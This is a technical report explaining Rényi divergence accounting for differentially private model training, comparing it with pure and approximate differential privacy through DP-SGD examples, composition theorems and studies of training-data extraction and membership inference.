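# Rényi divergence accounting for privately trained machine-learning models, compared with pure differential privacy

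## What does differential privacy promise about training data?

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for computing on data about people. A computation meets it if every output has nearly the same probability whether or not any one record is in the data. The definition comes from Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the revised version of a 2006 conference paper. At first, people used it mostly for statistics such as counts and tables. Engineers now also train neural networks under it, by adding random noise at every step. Training takes thousands of steps, each of which uses the data again, so engineers have to work out how much the steps reveal in total. Rényi accounting is one way to calculate this total. It is named after the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions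 are.

### What trained models give away

A trained model can reveal its training data, most plainly when a language model repeats it word for word. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the public training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open language model. They gave the model 50 tokens (word fragments) of each passage, and in 0.74% of cases it produced the next 50 exactly. Some text is easy to guess, so they ran the same test on 5,000 passages from entries dated after training ended, which gave a false-positive floor of 0.04%. With continuations of only ten tokens, the model matched 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent leak was predictable text. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, they calculated that 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would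 almost certainly come out word for word within 100,000 attempts.

Models reproduce much less training text when prompted with everyday sentences than with the openings of training documents. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested three fully open models and measured how many outputs contained a run of at least 50 tokens from the training data. The share was 9.0–13.6% with document openings as prompts and 0.4–0.9% with everyday sentences. With no prompt at all, OLMo 3 32B reached 41.4%, mostly code and coding exercises. Only 1.0–2.2% of the outputs prompted with document openings gave the document's true continuation, and most of those documents had duplicates in the training data.

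A model can also reveal that a record was in its training set, which is sensitive if the training set is one clinic's patient list. Attacks that try to establish this are called membership inference. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained 128 reference models on random halves of a pool of text. They then compared how well a target model predicted a given text with how well the reference models predicted it when trained with and without it. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack ranked as most likely to be members for a model with 140 million parameters, 713 were members. Guessing would have found about 500. Overall, the attack was weak under normal training conditions, with a less than 70% chance of ranking a random member above a random non-member. That chance rose to 79.7% for a model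 trained on its data ten times.

The model was unlikely to reproduce the texts that membership inference exposed. Extracting even the easiest of the 713 with 90% confidence would have taken about 230,000 attempts. A model can therefore pass a test for extraction and fail one for membership inference, which is a good reason to want a definition of privacy that doesn't depend on any particular attack.

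### Pure differential privacy

The definition needs two preliminary terms. A mechanism is a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and releases an output, for example an average with noise added. Two datasets are adjacent if they differ in one record. A mechanism M satisfies pure differential privacy, or ε-DP, if for every pair of adjacent datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs

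P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S].

The smaller ε is, the closer the output probabilities must be for any two datasets that differ in one record. At ε = 0, the output cannot depend on the data at all, so privacy is perfect but the model cannot learn anything from the data.

Randomised response, a survey technique from 1965, shows how this works. Each respondent has a secret bit, such as 1 for having evaded tax and 0 for not. They report the true bit with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite bit otherwise. With ε = ln 3, about 1.1, they tell the truth with probability 3/4. An evader is then three times as likely as a non-evader to report a 1, and a non-evader is three times as likely as an evader to report a 0. No single answer proves whether that person evaded tax, but the number of evaders can still be estimated by counting each reported 1 as 1.5 and each reported 0 as −0.5, which makes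 the errors cancel on average. If 400 of 1,000 people report a 1, the estimate is 600 − 300 = 300 evaders.

The same ratio limits what an attacker can come to believe. The attacker's odds that their target is in the data can grow by a factor of at most e^ε. If the attacker starts with a belief of 50%, no output can raise it above 75% when ε = ln 3, an example that *Lowering the cost of anonymization* uses to explain what ε means. The bound is reassuring at ε = 1 but not at ε = 10, where the same attacker's belief could rise to 99.995%. Yet *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide to the field, reports that deep learning projects usually relax the target to any ε up to 10. A proof at ε = 10 rules out little, so any further protection the model gives has to be shown in some other way.

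Differential privacy also does not prevent harm from conclusions that an attacker could draw without a person's data. Dwork and colleagues give the example of an attacker who knows that Alice smokes and reads a differentially private study linking smoking to lung disease. The attacker concludes that Alice is at high risk, but would have concluded the same if she had stayed out of the study, so the privacy guarantee still holds.

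"Differ in one record" can mean that one dataset has an extra record, or that one record has a different value in each dataset. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, and Ponomareva and colleagues describe a guarantee under replacement as roughly twice as strong as one under addition or removal with the same ε. This choice of adjacency affects every number quoted later, and two values of ε are comparable only if both use the same kind.

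### Sensitivity, noise and the privacy loss

The amount of noise a mechanism needs depends on how far one record can move the true answer, a quantity called the sensitivity. For a single number, the sensitivity is the largest possible change between adjacent datasets. For a list of numbers, the L1 sensitivity is the largest possible sum of the absolute changes, and the L2 sensitivity is the largest possible square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose a survey asks 100 yes/no questions and publishes the number of yeses to each. Adding one respondent who answers yes to every question raises all 100 counts by 1, so the L1 sensitivity is 100 but the L2 sensitivity is only 10.

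The Laplace mechanism adds noise with density proportional to exp(−|y|/b), where b is the L1 sensitivity divided by ε. Shifting this density by the sensitivity changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, which is the bound that pure differential privacy requires. For one count at ε = ln 3, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3, however many people are in the data. Estimating the same count by randomised response at the same ε gives a standard error of about 27 for 1,000 respondents. The Laplace mechanism's smaller error requires a trusted party who sees the true answers.

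Everything that follows in the theory of accounting rests on the privacy loss. Run the mechanism on D, look at the output o, and compute

L = ln( P[M(D) = o] / P[M(D′) = o] ),

with densities in place of probabilities if the output is continuous. L measures how strongly this particular output points to D over D′. The output is random, so L is a random variable too. In randomised response with ε = ln 3, take D to be the dataset where the respondent's bit is 1 and D′ the one where it is 0: L is ln 3 with probability 3/4 and −ln 3 with probability 1/4. For a Laplace count it lies somewhere between −ε and ε, and it sits exactly at one of the two ends whenever the noisy count falls outside the gap between the two true counts. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, puts pure differential privacy in these terms: L ≤ ε with probability 1,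 for every adjacent pair. It is a hard ceiling, and a mechanism that breaks it once in a trillion runs fails as surely as one that always breaks it.

The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ times the L2 sensitivity. For two neighboring datasets whose outputs before noise differ by the full sensitivity, the privacy loss is also normally distributed, with mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ. This loss has no maximum, so the mechanism does not satisfy pure ε-DP for any finite ε. Large losses are very rare, though. At σ = 4, the mean is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the loss exceeds 1 about five times in 100,000 runs and exceeds 2 less than once in 10¹⁴.

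### Approximate differential privacy

To admit mechanisms of this kind, approximate differential privacy, or (ε, δ)-DP, adds some slack to the inequality:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if its privacy loss L stays at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, but this condition is stricter than necessary. Steinke shows that the exact requirement is for the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−L)) to be at most δ. The contribution of a loss above ε therefore grows from near 0 towards 1 as the loss increases. For Gaussian noise with σ = 4 and ε = 1, the stricter condition requires a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, while the exact one requires only about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

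For some mechanisms, δ is the probability that privacy fails completely. A mechanism that publishes each person's full record with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0, yet at δ = 10⁻⁵ it would expose about ten people in a dataset of a million. The usual advice is therefore to set δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of records. With Gaussian noise, privacy degrades gradually instead of failing completely, and some finite ε holds for any δ above zero.

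The main reason to accept a nonzero δ is that Laplace noise, which doesn't need one, must be much larger than Gaussian noise in high dimensions. A list of one million numbers with Euclidean length 1 can have an L1 norm of 1,000. If one record can add any such list to a sum, then at ε = 0.5 the Laplace mechanism needs noise with a standard deviation of about 2,800 on every coordinate. The textbook rule for the Gaussian mechanism, valid for ε below 1, is σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, which gives 9.7 at the same ε with δ = 10⁻⁵. Neural networks have millions or billions of parameters, so private training nearly always uses Gaussian noise.

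The textbook formula adds more noise than necessary. ICLR Blogposts' *Building Blocks of Differentially Private Training* works through the release of an average salary at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The formula gives a noise standard deviation of 1,051, but a numerical solver finds that 806 is enough for the same mechanism and guarantee. Using the smaller value makes the published average more accurate.

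Two properties make it possible to train models with these small mechanisms. The first is immunity to post-processing, which means that nobody can weaken the guarantee by doing further computation on the output, whatever else they know, without using the original data again. The second is composition, which means that several private releases from the same data are still private together, though with a weaker guarantee than each has alone. Steinke gives the example of an employer who sees a running count of staff receiving prenatal care. If the count rises on the day a new employee starts, subtracting yesterday's count from today's reveals a pregnancy that neither count would reveal alone. Adding independent noise to each count makes the difference noisy too. But an employer who could request the same count with fresh noise every hour could soon average the noise away, so the guarantee has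 to account for the number of releases.

### DP-SGD, one line at a time

Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent. The program picks a small batch of examples, computes for each the gradient (the direction in which a change of the model's parameters would raise its error fastest), averages the gradients, and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, set out the private version now known as DP-SGD. Starting from random parameters, it repeats these operations T times:

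1. Draw a batch by including each training example independently with probability q, the sampling rate.
2. Compute the gradient of every example in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient to length C: if it is longer than C, scale it down to C, and otherwise leave it alone.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, where σ is the noise multiplier.
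6. Divide by the expected batch size, multiply by the learning rate, and subtract the result from the parameters.

Clipping in step 3 bounds the sensitivity of the gradient sum, because adding or removing one example can then change the sum by at most C. A raw gradient can be any size, so without clipping no amount of noise would be certain to hide it. With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) is unchanged. Ordinary training often clips gradients after averaging them, which would not be enough here because one huge gradient could still dominate the average. The noise has standard deviation σC, so the privacy calculation depends only on its ratio to C, which is σ. C still affects how well the model learns, since a low value distorts many gradients and a high value adds more noise.

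The noise can be larger than the signal. In a model with a million parameters and σ = 4, the noise vector in step 5 has a length of about 4,000 C, while the clipped gradients of 500 examples add up to at most 500 C. Training can still make progress because the noise points in a new random direction each time, while the gradients tend to point in similar directions. Larger batches increase the signal relative to the noise, so private training runs use very large ones. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an expected batch of 517,989 text sequences for Google's one-billion-parameter language model of the same name.

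Each pass through the six steps is one mechanism that outputs a noisy gradient. The parameter update is post-processing, and so is anything a user later does with the finished model. The whole run is a composition of T such mechanisms, so the guarantee from the standard analysis holds against an attacker who sees every noisy gradient, although most attackers will see only the final model. Abadi and colleagues also allow the attacker to know the full training procedure and to control some or even all of the other training data.

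This report uses their running example throughout: q = 0.01, σ = 4, T = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵, for which they computed a total ε of about 1.26. With a dataset of 50,000 images, the average batch holds 500 images, and the run amounts to 100 passes over the data, so each image enters about 100 batches on average. Here δ is half of 1/n, which is somewhat lax by the usual advice.

### Who the guarantee protects

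The definition of differential privacy refers to "one record", but the engineer must decide what counts as a record. Abadi and colleagues use one labelled image. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes *event-level privacy*, in which the unit is a single event, such as one transaction. Neither unit is a person, and one person may account for many images or events.

A guarantee for single examples extends to groups, but it weakens quickly as the group grows. If (ε, δ) covers a change to one example, then kε and k·e^(kε)·δ cover a change to k examples. Ponomareva and colleagues consider a user who contributes 20 examples to a model with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ for each. For the user as a whole, ε is 40 and δ is 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. They suggest either treating all of a user's examples as a single record, which requires a different training procedure, or allowing each user fewer examples.

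The language model VaultGemma uses a sequence of 1,024 tokens as its unit of privacy, with ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Sinha and colleagues packed documents into these sequences, so a long document may span several, and a repeated sequence counts as a separate record each time. Their sampling drew a single document up to seven times. By the group rule above, a passage that ended up in seven sequences would have ε = 14 and δ of about 10⁻³, which is a very weak guarantee. Barmina and colleagues found that models reproduce repeated text most, so the formal guarantee is weakest for the text most likely to be reproduced.

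Tests on the finished model were still encouraging. Sinha and colleagues tried about a million training samples, using 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. They found no exact or near-exact reproduction, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some. Such a test can miss text that a different prompt would extract, and Cooper and colleagues warn against taking a failed extraction as proof that the model has memorised nothing. The result also doesn't settle what unit the guarantee should have protected. A secret about one person can appear in messages written by several others, and then even a guarantee for each user covers only what that user wrote.

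## Why do pure and (ε, δ) accounting give poor bounds for long training runs?

Pure and approximate differential privacy each have correct rules for adding up the privacy loss from many releases, but these rules give poor bounds for long training runs. Under pure differential privacy, the total for Gaussian noise is infinite, and a type of noise that makes it finite would have to be far too large for a neural network to learn anything. Accounting with (ε, δ) pairs gives a finite total for Gaussian noise, but that total is several times larger than necessary.

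### Gaussian noise under the pure definition

To see why no finite ε covers Gaussian noise, take a single number with sensitivity 1, released at σ = 4, and suppose the true answer is 1 on D and 0 on D′. If the noisy output is t, the squares in the two normal densities cancel, and the privacy loss is

L = (2t − 1)/32.

This is a straight line in t, so for any ε, every output above 16ε + 0.5 breaks the bound. For ε = 10, those are outputs above 160.5, which have probability below 10⁻³⁴⁷. Adding more noise only makes the line less steep. Cutting off the noise's tails makes things worse. If the noise could never exceed 100, an output of 100.5 would be possible on D and impossible on D′, so anyone who saw it would know which dataset it came from.

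### Pure guarantees add up in full

Laplace noise satisfies the pure definition, so an engineer could use it in place of Gaussian noise and add up the ε values of the steps. Mechanisms that satisfy pure differential privacy with ε₁, …, ε_k together satisfy it with ε₁ + … + ε_k. Steinke's proof uses the independence of the noise, which makes the probability of a sequence of outputs a product. The ratio of its probabilities under two adjacent datasets is then a product of ratios that are each at most e^(ε_i). The rule also holds when each mechanism depends on earlier outputs, as it must for training, where the program computes every gradient at parameters that depend on earlier noisy gradients.

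For k counts released with Laplace noise, no pure bound smaller than kε holds. Suppose one person's record raises each count by 1. If every noisy count lands above both of its possible true values, each privacy loss is at its maximum and the total is exactly kε. The pure bound has to cover this case, however unlikely it is. Steinke points out that it requires all k noise draws to be positive, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵏ, or about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ for 10,000 releases.

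### The noise that pure training would need

Abadi and colleagues reached ε = 1.26 at δ = 10⁻⁵ over the 10,000 steps of the running example. Suppose an engineer wants the same ε with δ = 0, for a model with one million parameters and a clipping norm of C = 1.

Under linear addition, each step gets an ε of 1.26/10,000, or 0.000126. Because random sampling puts each example in only one batch in a hundred, the mechanism that acts on the batch can use an ε about a hundred times as large, or 0.0125. The L1 norm of a clipped gradient with a million coordinates can reach 1,000, so the Laplace mechanism needs a scale of 1,000/0.0125, or about 80,000. The noise on every coordinate then has a standard deviation of about 113,000.

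Laplace noise is a poor fit for gradients clipped in L2 norm. In *On the Geometry of Differential Privacy*, Hardt and Talwar (2009) introduced noise whose density at z is proportional to exp(−ε‖z‖), where ‖z‖ can be any norm. Moving the true answer by a vector of norm 1 changes ‖z‖ by at most 1, so the density changes by a factor of at most e^ε. *Structure and Sensitivity in Differential Privacy* (2018) describes these K-norm mechanisms as a family that includes the Laplace mechanism, which uses the L1 norm. With the L2 norm, the noise on each of d coordinates has a standard deviation of √(d + 1)/ε, or about 80,000 here, which is smaller than that of Laplace noise by a factor of √2.

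| Noise | Guarantee for the whole run | Standard deviation per coordinate | Typical length of the noise vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | ε = 1.26, δ = 10⁻⁵ | 4 | 4,000 |
| L2-shaped | ε = 1.26, pure | 80,000 | 80 million |
| Laplace | ε = 1.26, pure | 113,000 | 113 million |

Averaging over all 10,000 steps shrinks the noise by a factor of 100. Gaussian noise then has a length of about 40, well below the largest possible signal of 500, while L2-shaped noise still has a length of 800,000.

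Pure differential privacy would require too much noise even with fewer steps. If the engineer used the whole ε of 1.26 on one gradient over all 50,000 images, the noise would have a length of about 794,000 and the signal at most 50,000.

A better noise shape would not help much either, as an argument by Hardt and Talwar shows. They consider all the datasets that differ from a reference dataset in k records. The true gradient sums of these datasets can lie anywhere in a ball of radius k. In d dimensions, this ball can hold e^d points separated by distances proportional to k. Suppose a mechanism's output lands near the right point at least half the time, whichever of these datasets it runs on. Changing one record can lower a probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so on the reference dataset the output must land near each of the e^d points with probability at least ½e^(−kε). If k is d/(2ε),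 these probabilities add up to more than 1, which is impossible. The typical error of any pure mechanism must therefore be at least some constant times d/ε, and L2-shaped noise already comes within a constant factor of that.

The argument depends on probabilities as small as e^(−d/2). If δ is larger than that, the far-away points no longer constrain the mechanism, so even an extremely small δ can make a big difference to the noise when d is large.

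### What pure learning has achieved

People have nevertheless trained models under pure differential privacy, mostly by making very few releases. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, trained logistic regression and support vector machine classifiers in two ways. Output perturbation trains the model normally, then adds noise to its parameters. Objective perturbation adds a random term to the function that training minimises, then minimises the result. In their experiments on demographic and benchmark data, objective perturbation usually produced better classifiers. Both methods need a function with a single, well-defined minimum, so that one record cannot move the minimum far, but the training loss of a neural network does not have this shape.

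A more general method is the exponential mechanism, which picks an output at random and gives better outputs a higher probability. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, used it to draw the model's parameters θ with a density proportional to exp(−ε · loss(θ)), where the loss is the total over all training examples. One record can change the total loss at any θ only by a limited amount, so it changes the density only by a limited factor. Training then becomes a single release, so there are no per-step privacy losses to add up. However, the sample is hard to draw. Standard sampling methods come close to the right distribution in total probability, which would leave a small δ. A pure guarantee requires the density to be right to within a constant factor everywhere, and Bassily and colleagues found a polynomial-time method that achieves this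 when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped).

The loss in accuracy from private training can be measured by how far the model's total loss exceeds the lowest possible. The losses here are scaled so that this excess is at most n, the number of records, for any θ. On the hardest convex problems, ignoring constants and logarithms, the best possible excess for a model with p parameters is p/ε under pure differential privacy and √p/ε under (ε, δ). With a million parameters, 50,000 records and ε = 1.26, √p/ε is only 794, but p/ε is about 794,000. That is above n, so any θ already meets the pure bound. With 100 parameters, the pure bound falls to 79 and the (ε, δ) bound to 8. These are worst cases, and real gradients may be easier, but no known method exploits that well enough to train a large neural network under pure differential privacy.

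Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Purifying Approximate Differential Privacy with Randomized Post-processing*, start from an (ε, δ) guarantee and remove the δ afterwards. They take the algorithm's output, occasionally replace it with a random point from the allowed region, and then add Laplace noise. An (ε, δ) mechanism differs from a pure one only in where it puts about δ of its probability. In d dimensions, a ball of radius r holds a fraction of roughly r^d of the region's volume, so the missing probability δ can come from points within a distance of about δ^(1/d). The added noise only has to hide a shift of that size.

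This method works well in low dimensions. But with a million dimensions and δ = 10⁻⁵, δ^(1/d) is 0.99999, so the noise would have to be about as wide as the region. With the settings that Lin and colleagues give for private gradient descent, the running example would need a δ of about 10^(−16.6 million). Gaussian noise grows with the square root of ln(1/δ), so the original training would need roughly 1,800 times as much noise as it does at δ = 10⁻⁵.

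Purification mainly saves computing time. On convex problems, it matches the accuracy of the exponential mechanism up to logarithmic factors. For a problem with the dimensions of the running example, the formulas that Lin and colleagues compare give a few billion operations for purification and about 10³⁸ for the exponential mechanism. They leave deep learning to future work.

Other methods avoid noisy gradients entirely. *Optimal Rates for Pure ε-Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* (Lowy, 2026) studies convex problems in which a few examples may have enormous gradients. For these problems, clipping gradients and adding noise at each step is optimal under zero-concentrated differential privacy, a relaxation based on the Rényi divergence, but not under the pure definition, where privacy losses add up linearly. Lowy's algorithm instead modifies each example's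 loss function to cap its slope, finds the minimum and releases it with L2-shaped noise. It then repeats this within a smaller region around the released point. A few rounds bring it within logarithmic factors of the best possible accuracy, but the error still grows with d/(nε).

Pure differential privacy requires a lot of noise when one record can change many coordinates at once or when a computation uses the data many times, and both happen in DP-SGD. Lin and colleagues call its poor accuracy "oftentimes a myth", and they are right for many statistics. In a histogram, for example, each person adds 1 to a single bin, so the L1 and L2 sensitivities are both 1. At ε = 0.5, Laplace noise then has a standard deviation of 2.8 per bin, while the textbook Gaussian rule requires 9.7 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

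### One Gaussian release satisfies many (ε, δ) pairs

Approximate differential privacy allows Gaussian noise, but a single pair describes it poorly. For a release with sensitivity 1, the smallest valid δ at each ε is

δ(ε) = Φ(1/(2σ) − εσ) − e^ε · Φ(−1/(2σ) − εσ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Every point on this curve is a true statement about the same mechanism. The table gives three of them for σ = 4, next to a mechanism that publishes the entire dataset with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ and otherwise publishes nothing.

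| ε | δ for Gaussian noise, σ = 4 | δ for publishing everything with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.0 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.5 | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

At ε = 1 the two mechanisms have the same guarantee, although nobody would consider them equally safe. Mironov (2017) points out in *Rényi Differential Privacy* that an engineer cannot tell from a single (ε, δ) pair whether a failure means a gradual loss of privacy or total exposure.

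With Gaussian noise at σ = 4, only about one in 25,000 of the runs whose privacy loss exceeds 1 has a loss above 1.5. At a loss of 1.5, an attacker who started out 50% sure that a person was in the data becomes only 82% sure, so the person can still plausibly deny it. When the other mechanism fails, the attacker sees the person's record.

The difference matters even more when an accountant adds up many steps. An accountant that uses only the pair (1, 2.9 × 10⁻⁶) for each step must give a total that also holds for a mechanism that publishes the whole dataset with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ at each step. Over 10,000 steps, that mechanism would expose the dataset with a probability of nearly 3%, so the total δ cannot be smaller than that. Starting from (1.5, 8 × 10⁻¹¹) instead brings the sum of the δs below 10⁻⁶, but the accountant then has to add up a larger ε.

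### Basic and advanced composition

The basic rule for pairs is the same as for pure guarantees: k releases that each satisfy (ε, δ) together satisfy (kε, kδ). The advanced composition theorem, which Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved in 2010, gives a much smaller ε in return for a little more δ. For any δ′ above zero, the k releases together satisfy (ε′, kδ + δ′) with

ε′ = ε · √(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

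The improvement comes from losses that cancel. For example, suppose a mechanism gives 10,000 randomised responses about the same secret bit, each with ε = 0.01, so that each reports the true bit with probability 0.5025. Each response adds either 0.01 or −0.01 to the total privacy loss. The basic rule bounds the total at 100, which would require all 10,000 responses to be the same, but the total has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.

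The theorem's first term corresponds to this spread and grows with √k, as the distance covered by a random walk does. The second corresponds to this mean, the slow drift towards the truth. With δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the terms are 4.8 and 1.0, for a total of 5.8. The second term is about twice the true mean, and Dwork (2022), in *Differential privacy*, notes that later work halved it. With the same δ′ and a small ε, the theorem gives a tighter bound than plain addition only after about 23 releases.

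In 2015, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath found an exact rule for composing identical (ε, δ) pairs. For the 10,000 randomised responses, it gives a total ε of about 4.4. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (Murtagh and Vadhan, 2015) reports that the exact rule typically lowers ε′ by 30–40% compared with the advanced composition theorem. No rule can avoid growth with √k, because the leakage from repeated randomised response already grows at that rate.

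"Exact" here means exact for the worst mechanism that satisfies the pair. With probability δ, that mechanism reveals the secret, and otherwise it performs randomised response with the given ε. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath showed that anyone holding its output could imitate any other (ε, δ) mechanism on two adjacent datasets, so no other mechanism can leak more. Gaussian noise leaks much less. At σ = 4 its average privacy loss per release is 0.03, while randomised response with ε = 1 has an average loss of 0.46, about fifteen times as much. An accountant that replaces the Gaussian release with the pair (1, 2.9 × 10⁻⁶) has to use the larger figure at every step.

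Long runs make this worse, because every step needs a tiny δ of its own. Suppose an engineer wants a total δ of 10⁻⁵ over 10,000 Gaussian releases and reserves half of it for δ′. Each release then gets a δ of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which gives an ε of 6.6/σ under the textbook rule, although the actual loss has a standard deviation of only 1/σ. The advanced theorem treats this rare, extreme value as the ordinary size of each step's loss, and then adds a second margin for rare events in the total through ln(1/δ′).

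Only the second margin is necessary. A sum of thousands of independent losses is unlikely to be extreme even if a few of them are, so bounding the tail of the total is enough. Abadi and colleagues calculated that composing pairs requires more noise in DP-SGD by a factor of √ln(T/δ), which is about 4.6 for their settings, ignoring constants. In the running example, composing pairs gives a total ε of 9.34 instead of 1.26.

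### Mixing different mechanisms

The advanced composition theorem assumes that every release has the same (ε, δ) pair, but releases in real projects vary more. An engineer might use a private count to set the clipping norm, lower the noise halfway through training, and publish a noisy accuracy figure at the end. Each of these mechanisms may have its own curve of valid pairs, and the engineer has to pick one point from every curve before adding anything up. The best choice on one curve depends on the choices on the others and on the final δ. With ten mechanisms and twenty candidate pairs for each, there are about 10¹³ combinations. Composing in stages does not avoid the problem, since every use of the theorem produces a new range of pairs, one for each δ′. Mironov calls the result a "combinatorial explosion" of parameters.

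Even after the engineer has fixed all the pairs, the exact total is hard to compute. Murtagh and Vadhan proved that for pairs (ε₁, δ₁), …, (ε_k, δ_k) and a target δ_g, the best total is the smallest ε_g ≥ 0 that satisfies

"The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy" gives the tightest general bound available when only each step's (ε_i, δ_i) guarantee is known. A run of k such steps is guaranteed to be (ε_g, δ_g)-differentially private exactly when Σ_S max{0, e^(sum of ε_i in S) − e^(ε_g) · e^(sum of ε_i outside S)} / Π(1 + e^(ε_i)) ≤ 1 − (1 − δ_g)/Π(1 − δ_i), where S ranges over all subsets of the k steps. Even this bound can be loose for long training runs, because it must hold for every mechanism that satisfies the same per-step guarantees, including mechanisms that leak more than the Gaussian noise typically used in private training. Rényi accounting can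 give a tighter bound because it uses the divergence of the actual noise mechanism at each step, adds these divergences over the run, and converts the total to an (ε, δ) guarantee only at the end.

The sum on the left runs over every subset S of the k releases. Each subset represents one possible outcome of the randomised responses, in which the releases in S point to one dataset and the rest point to the other. If all the ε_i are equal, only the size of S matters, so there are k + 1 distinct cases. If they differ, there can be 2ᵏ separate terms, or about a trillion for 40 releases.

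Murtagh and Vadhan also showed that the problem is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Nobody knows a fast method for this, and there is almost certainly no general shortcut. The problem remains #P-complete even when every δ_i is zero and the ε_i add up to a small constant.

The hardness is less of an obstacle in practice because the same paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the best total as closely as one likes. The algorithm is used in a tool that helps researchers divide a privacy budget among the statistics they want to publish. A more serious limitation is that the algorithm starts from one (ε, δ) pair per mechanism, so it computes the total for the worst mechanisms that fit those pairs. Mironov observed in 2017 that none of these composition results could use the fact that a mechanism satisfies several pairs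 at once.

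## What does a bound on the Rényi divergence of order α say?

The Rényi divergence is an average over all outputs, with extra weight on those that reveal the most, whereas a single (ε, δ) pair describes one point in the tail of the privacy loss. The order α, a number above 1, sets how much extra weight those outputs get.

Let P be the distribution of a mechanism's output on a dataset D, and Q its distribution on an adjacent dataset D′. The privacy loss L is ln(P/Q) at an output drawn from P. The Rényi divergence of order α is

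D_α(P‖Q) = ln( E_P[e^((α−1)L)] ) / (α − 1).

The exponential makes large losses count for much more than small ones. The logarithm and the division bring the result back to the scale of L, so it lies between the average loss and the largest possible loss. Information theorists have used this divergence since Alfréd Rényi introduced it in 1961. They often write it as ln( E_Q[(P/Q)^α] )/(α − 1), which has the same value because averaging over P is the same as averaging over Q with an extra factor of P/Q.

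In randomised response with ε = ln 3, the ratio e^L is 3 with probability 3/4 and 1/3 with probability 1/4. At order 2, the divergence is the logarithm of the average ratio, ln(7/3), or 0.85. At order 10, the formula averages the ninth powers of the ratios. The larger power is 19,683 and the smaller is nearly zero, so the divergence rises to 1.07, which is close to the maximum loss of 1.10 and well above the average loss of 0.55.

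The order matters much more when the revealing outputs are rare. Suppose a mechanism raises a flag in one run in 400 on D, but in one run in 400 million on D′. A flag has a privacy loss of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, and is almost proof that the data was D. Yet the average loss is only 0.032, about the same as for Gaussian noise with σ = 4. The divergence of order 2, however, is 7.8 for this mechanism and 0.06 for the Gaussian noise.

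### From the average loss to the maximum

As α falls towards 1, the divergence approaches the average privacy loss, E[L], which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If s = α − 1 is tiny, e^(sL) is close to 1 + sL, so the logarithm of its average is close to s·E[L], and dividing by s leaves E[L]. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a poor privacy standard on its own because, as Steinke points out, rare bad events affect it so little that a limit strict enough to exclude bad mechanisms would also exclude the good ones.

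As α increases, the divergence approaches the maximum loss. Suppose the largest loss is m and occurs with probability p. The average of e^(sL) then lies between p·e^(sm) and e^(sm), so the divergence lies between m + ln(p)/s and m. As s increases, ln(p)/s approaches 0, however small p is. A mechanism therefore satisfies pure ε-DP exactly when its divergence of order ∞ is at most ε for every pair of adjacent datasets.

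Between these ends, the divergence never falls as the order rises. To prove it, take two orders with 1 < α < β, let X = e^((α−1)L), and let k = (β − 1)/(α − 1), which is greater than 1. The function x^k is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives

(E[X])^k ≤ E[X^k] = E[e^((β−1)L)].

The logarithm of the left side is k(α − 1)·D_α, which equals (β − 1)·D_α. The logarithm of the right side is (β − 1)·D_β. Dividing both by β − 1 gives D_α ≤ D_β. A bound at order 10 therefore also holds at every lower order, though it is often loose there.

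The same convexity argument shows that post-processing cannot raise the divergence. Merging two outputs into one replaces their two ratios P/Q with a weighted average of them. Raising an average to the power α gives at most the average of the powers, so the new divergence is no larger than the old one.

A mechanism M satisfies Rényi differential privacy (RDP) at order α with bound R(α) if D_α(M(D)‖M(D′)) ≤ R(α) for every pair of adjacent datasets D and D′, in both directions. Mironov writes the bound as ε and calls the guarantee (α, ε)-RDP, but unlike the ε of pure differential privacy, this ε does not cap the privacy loss.

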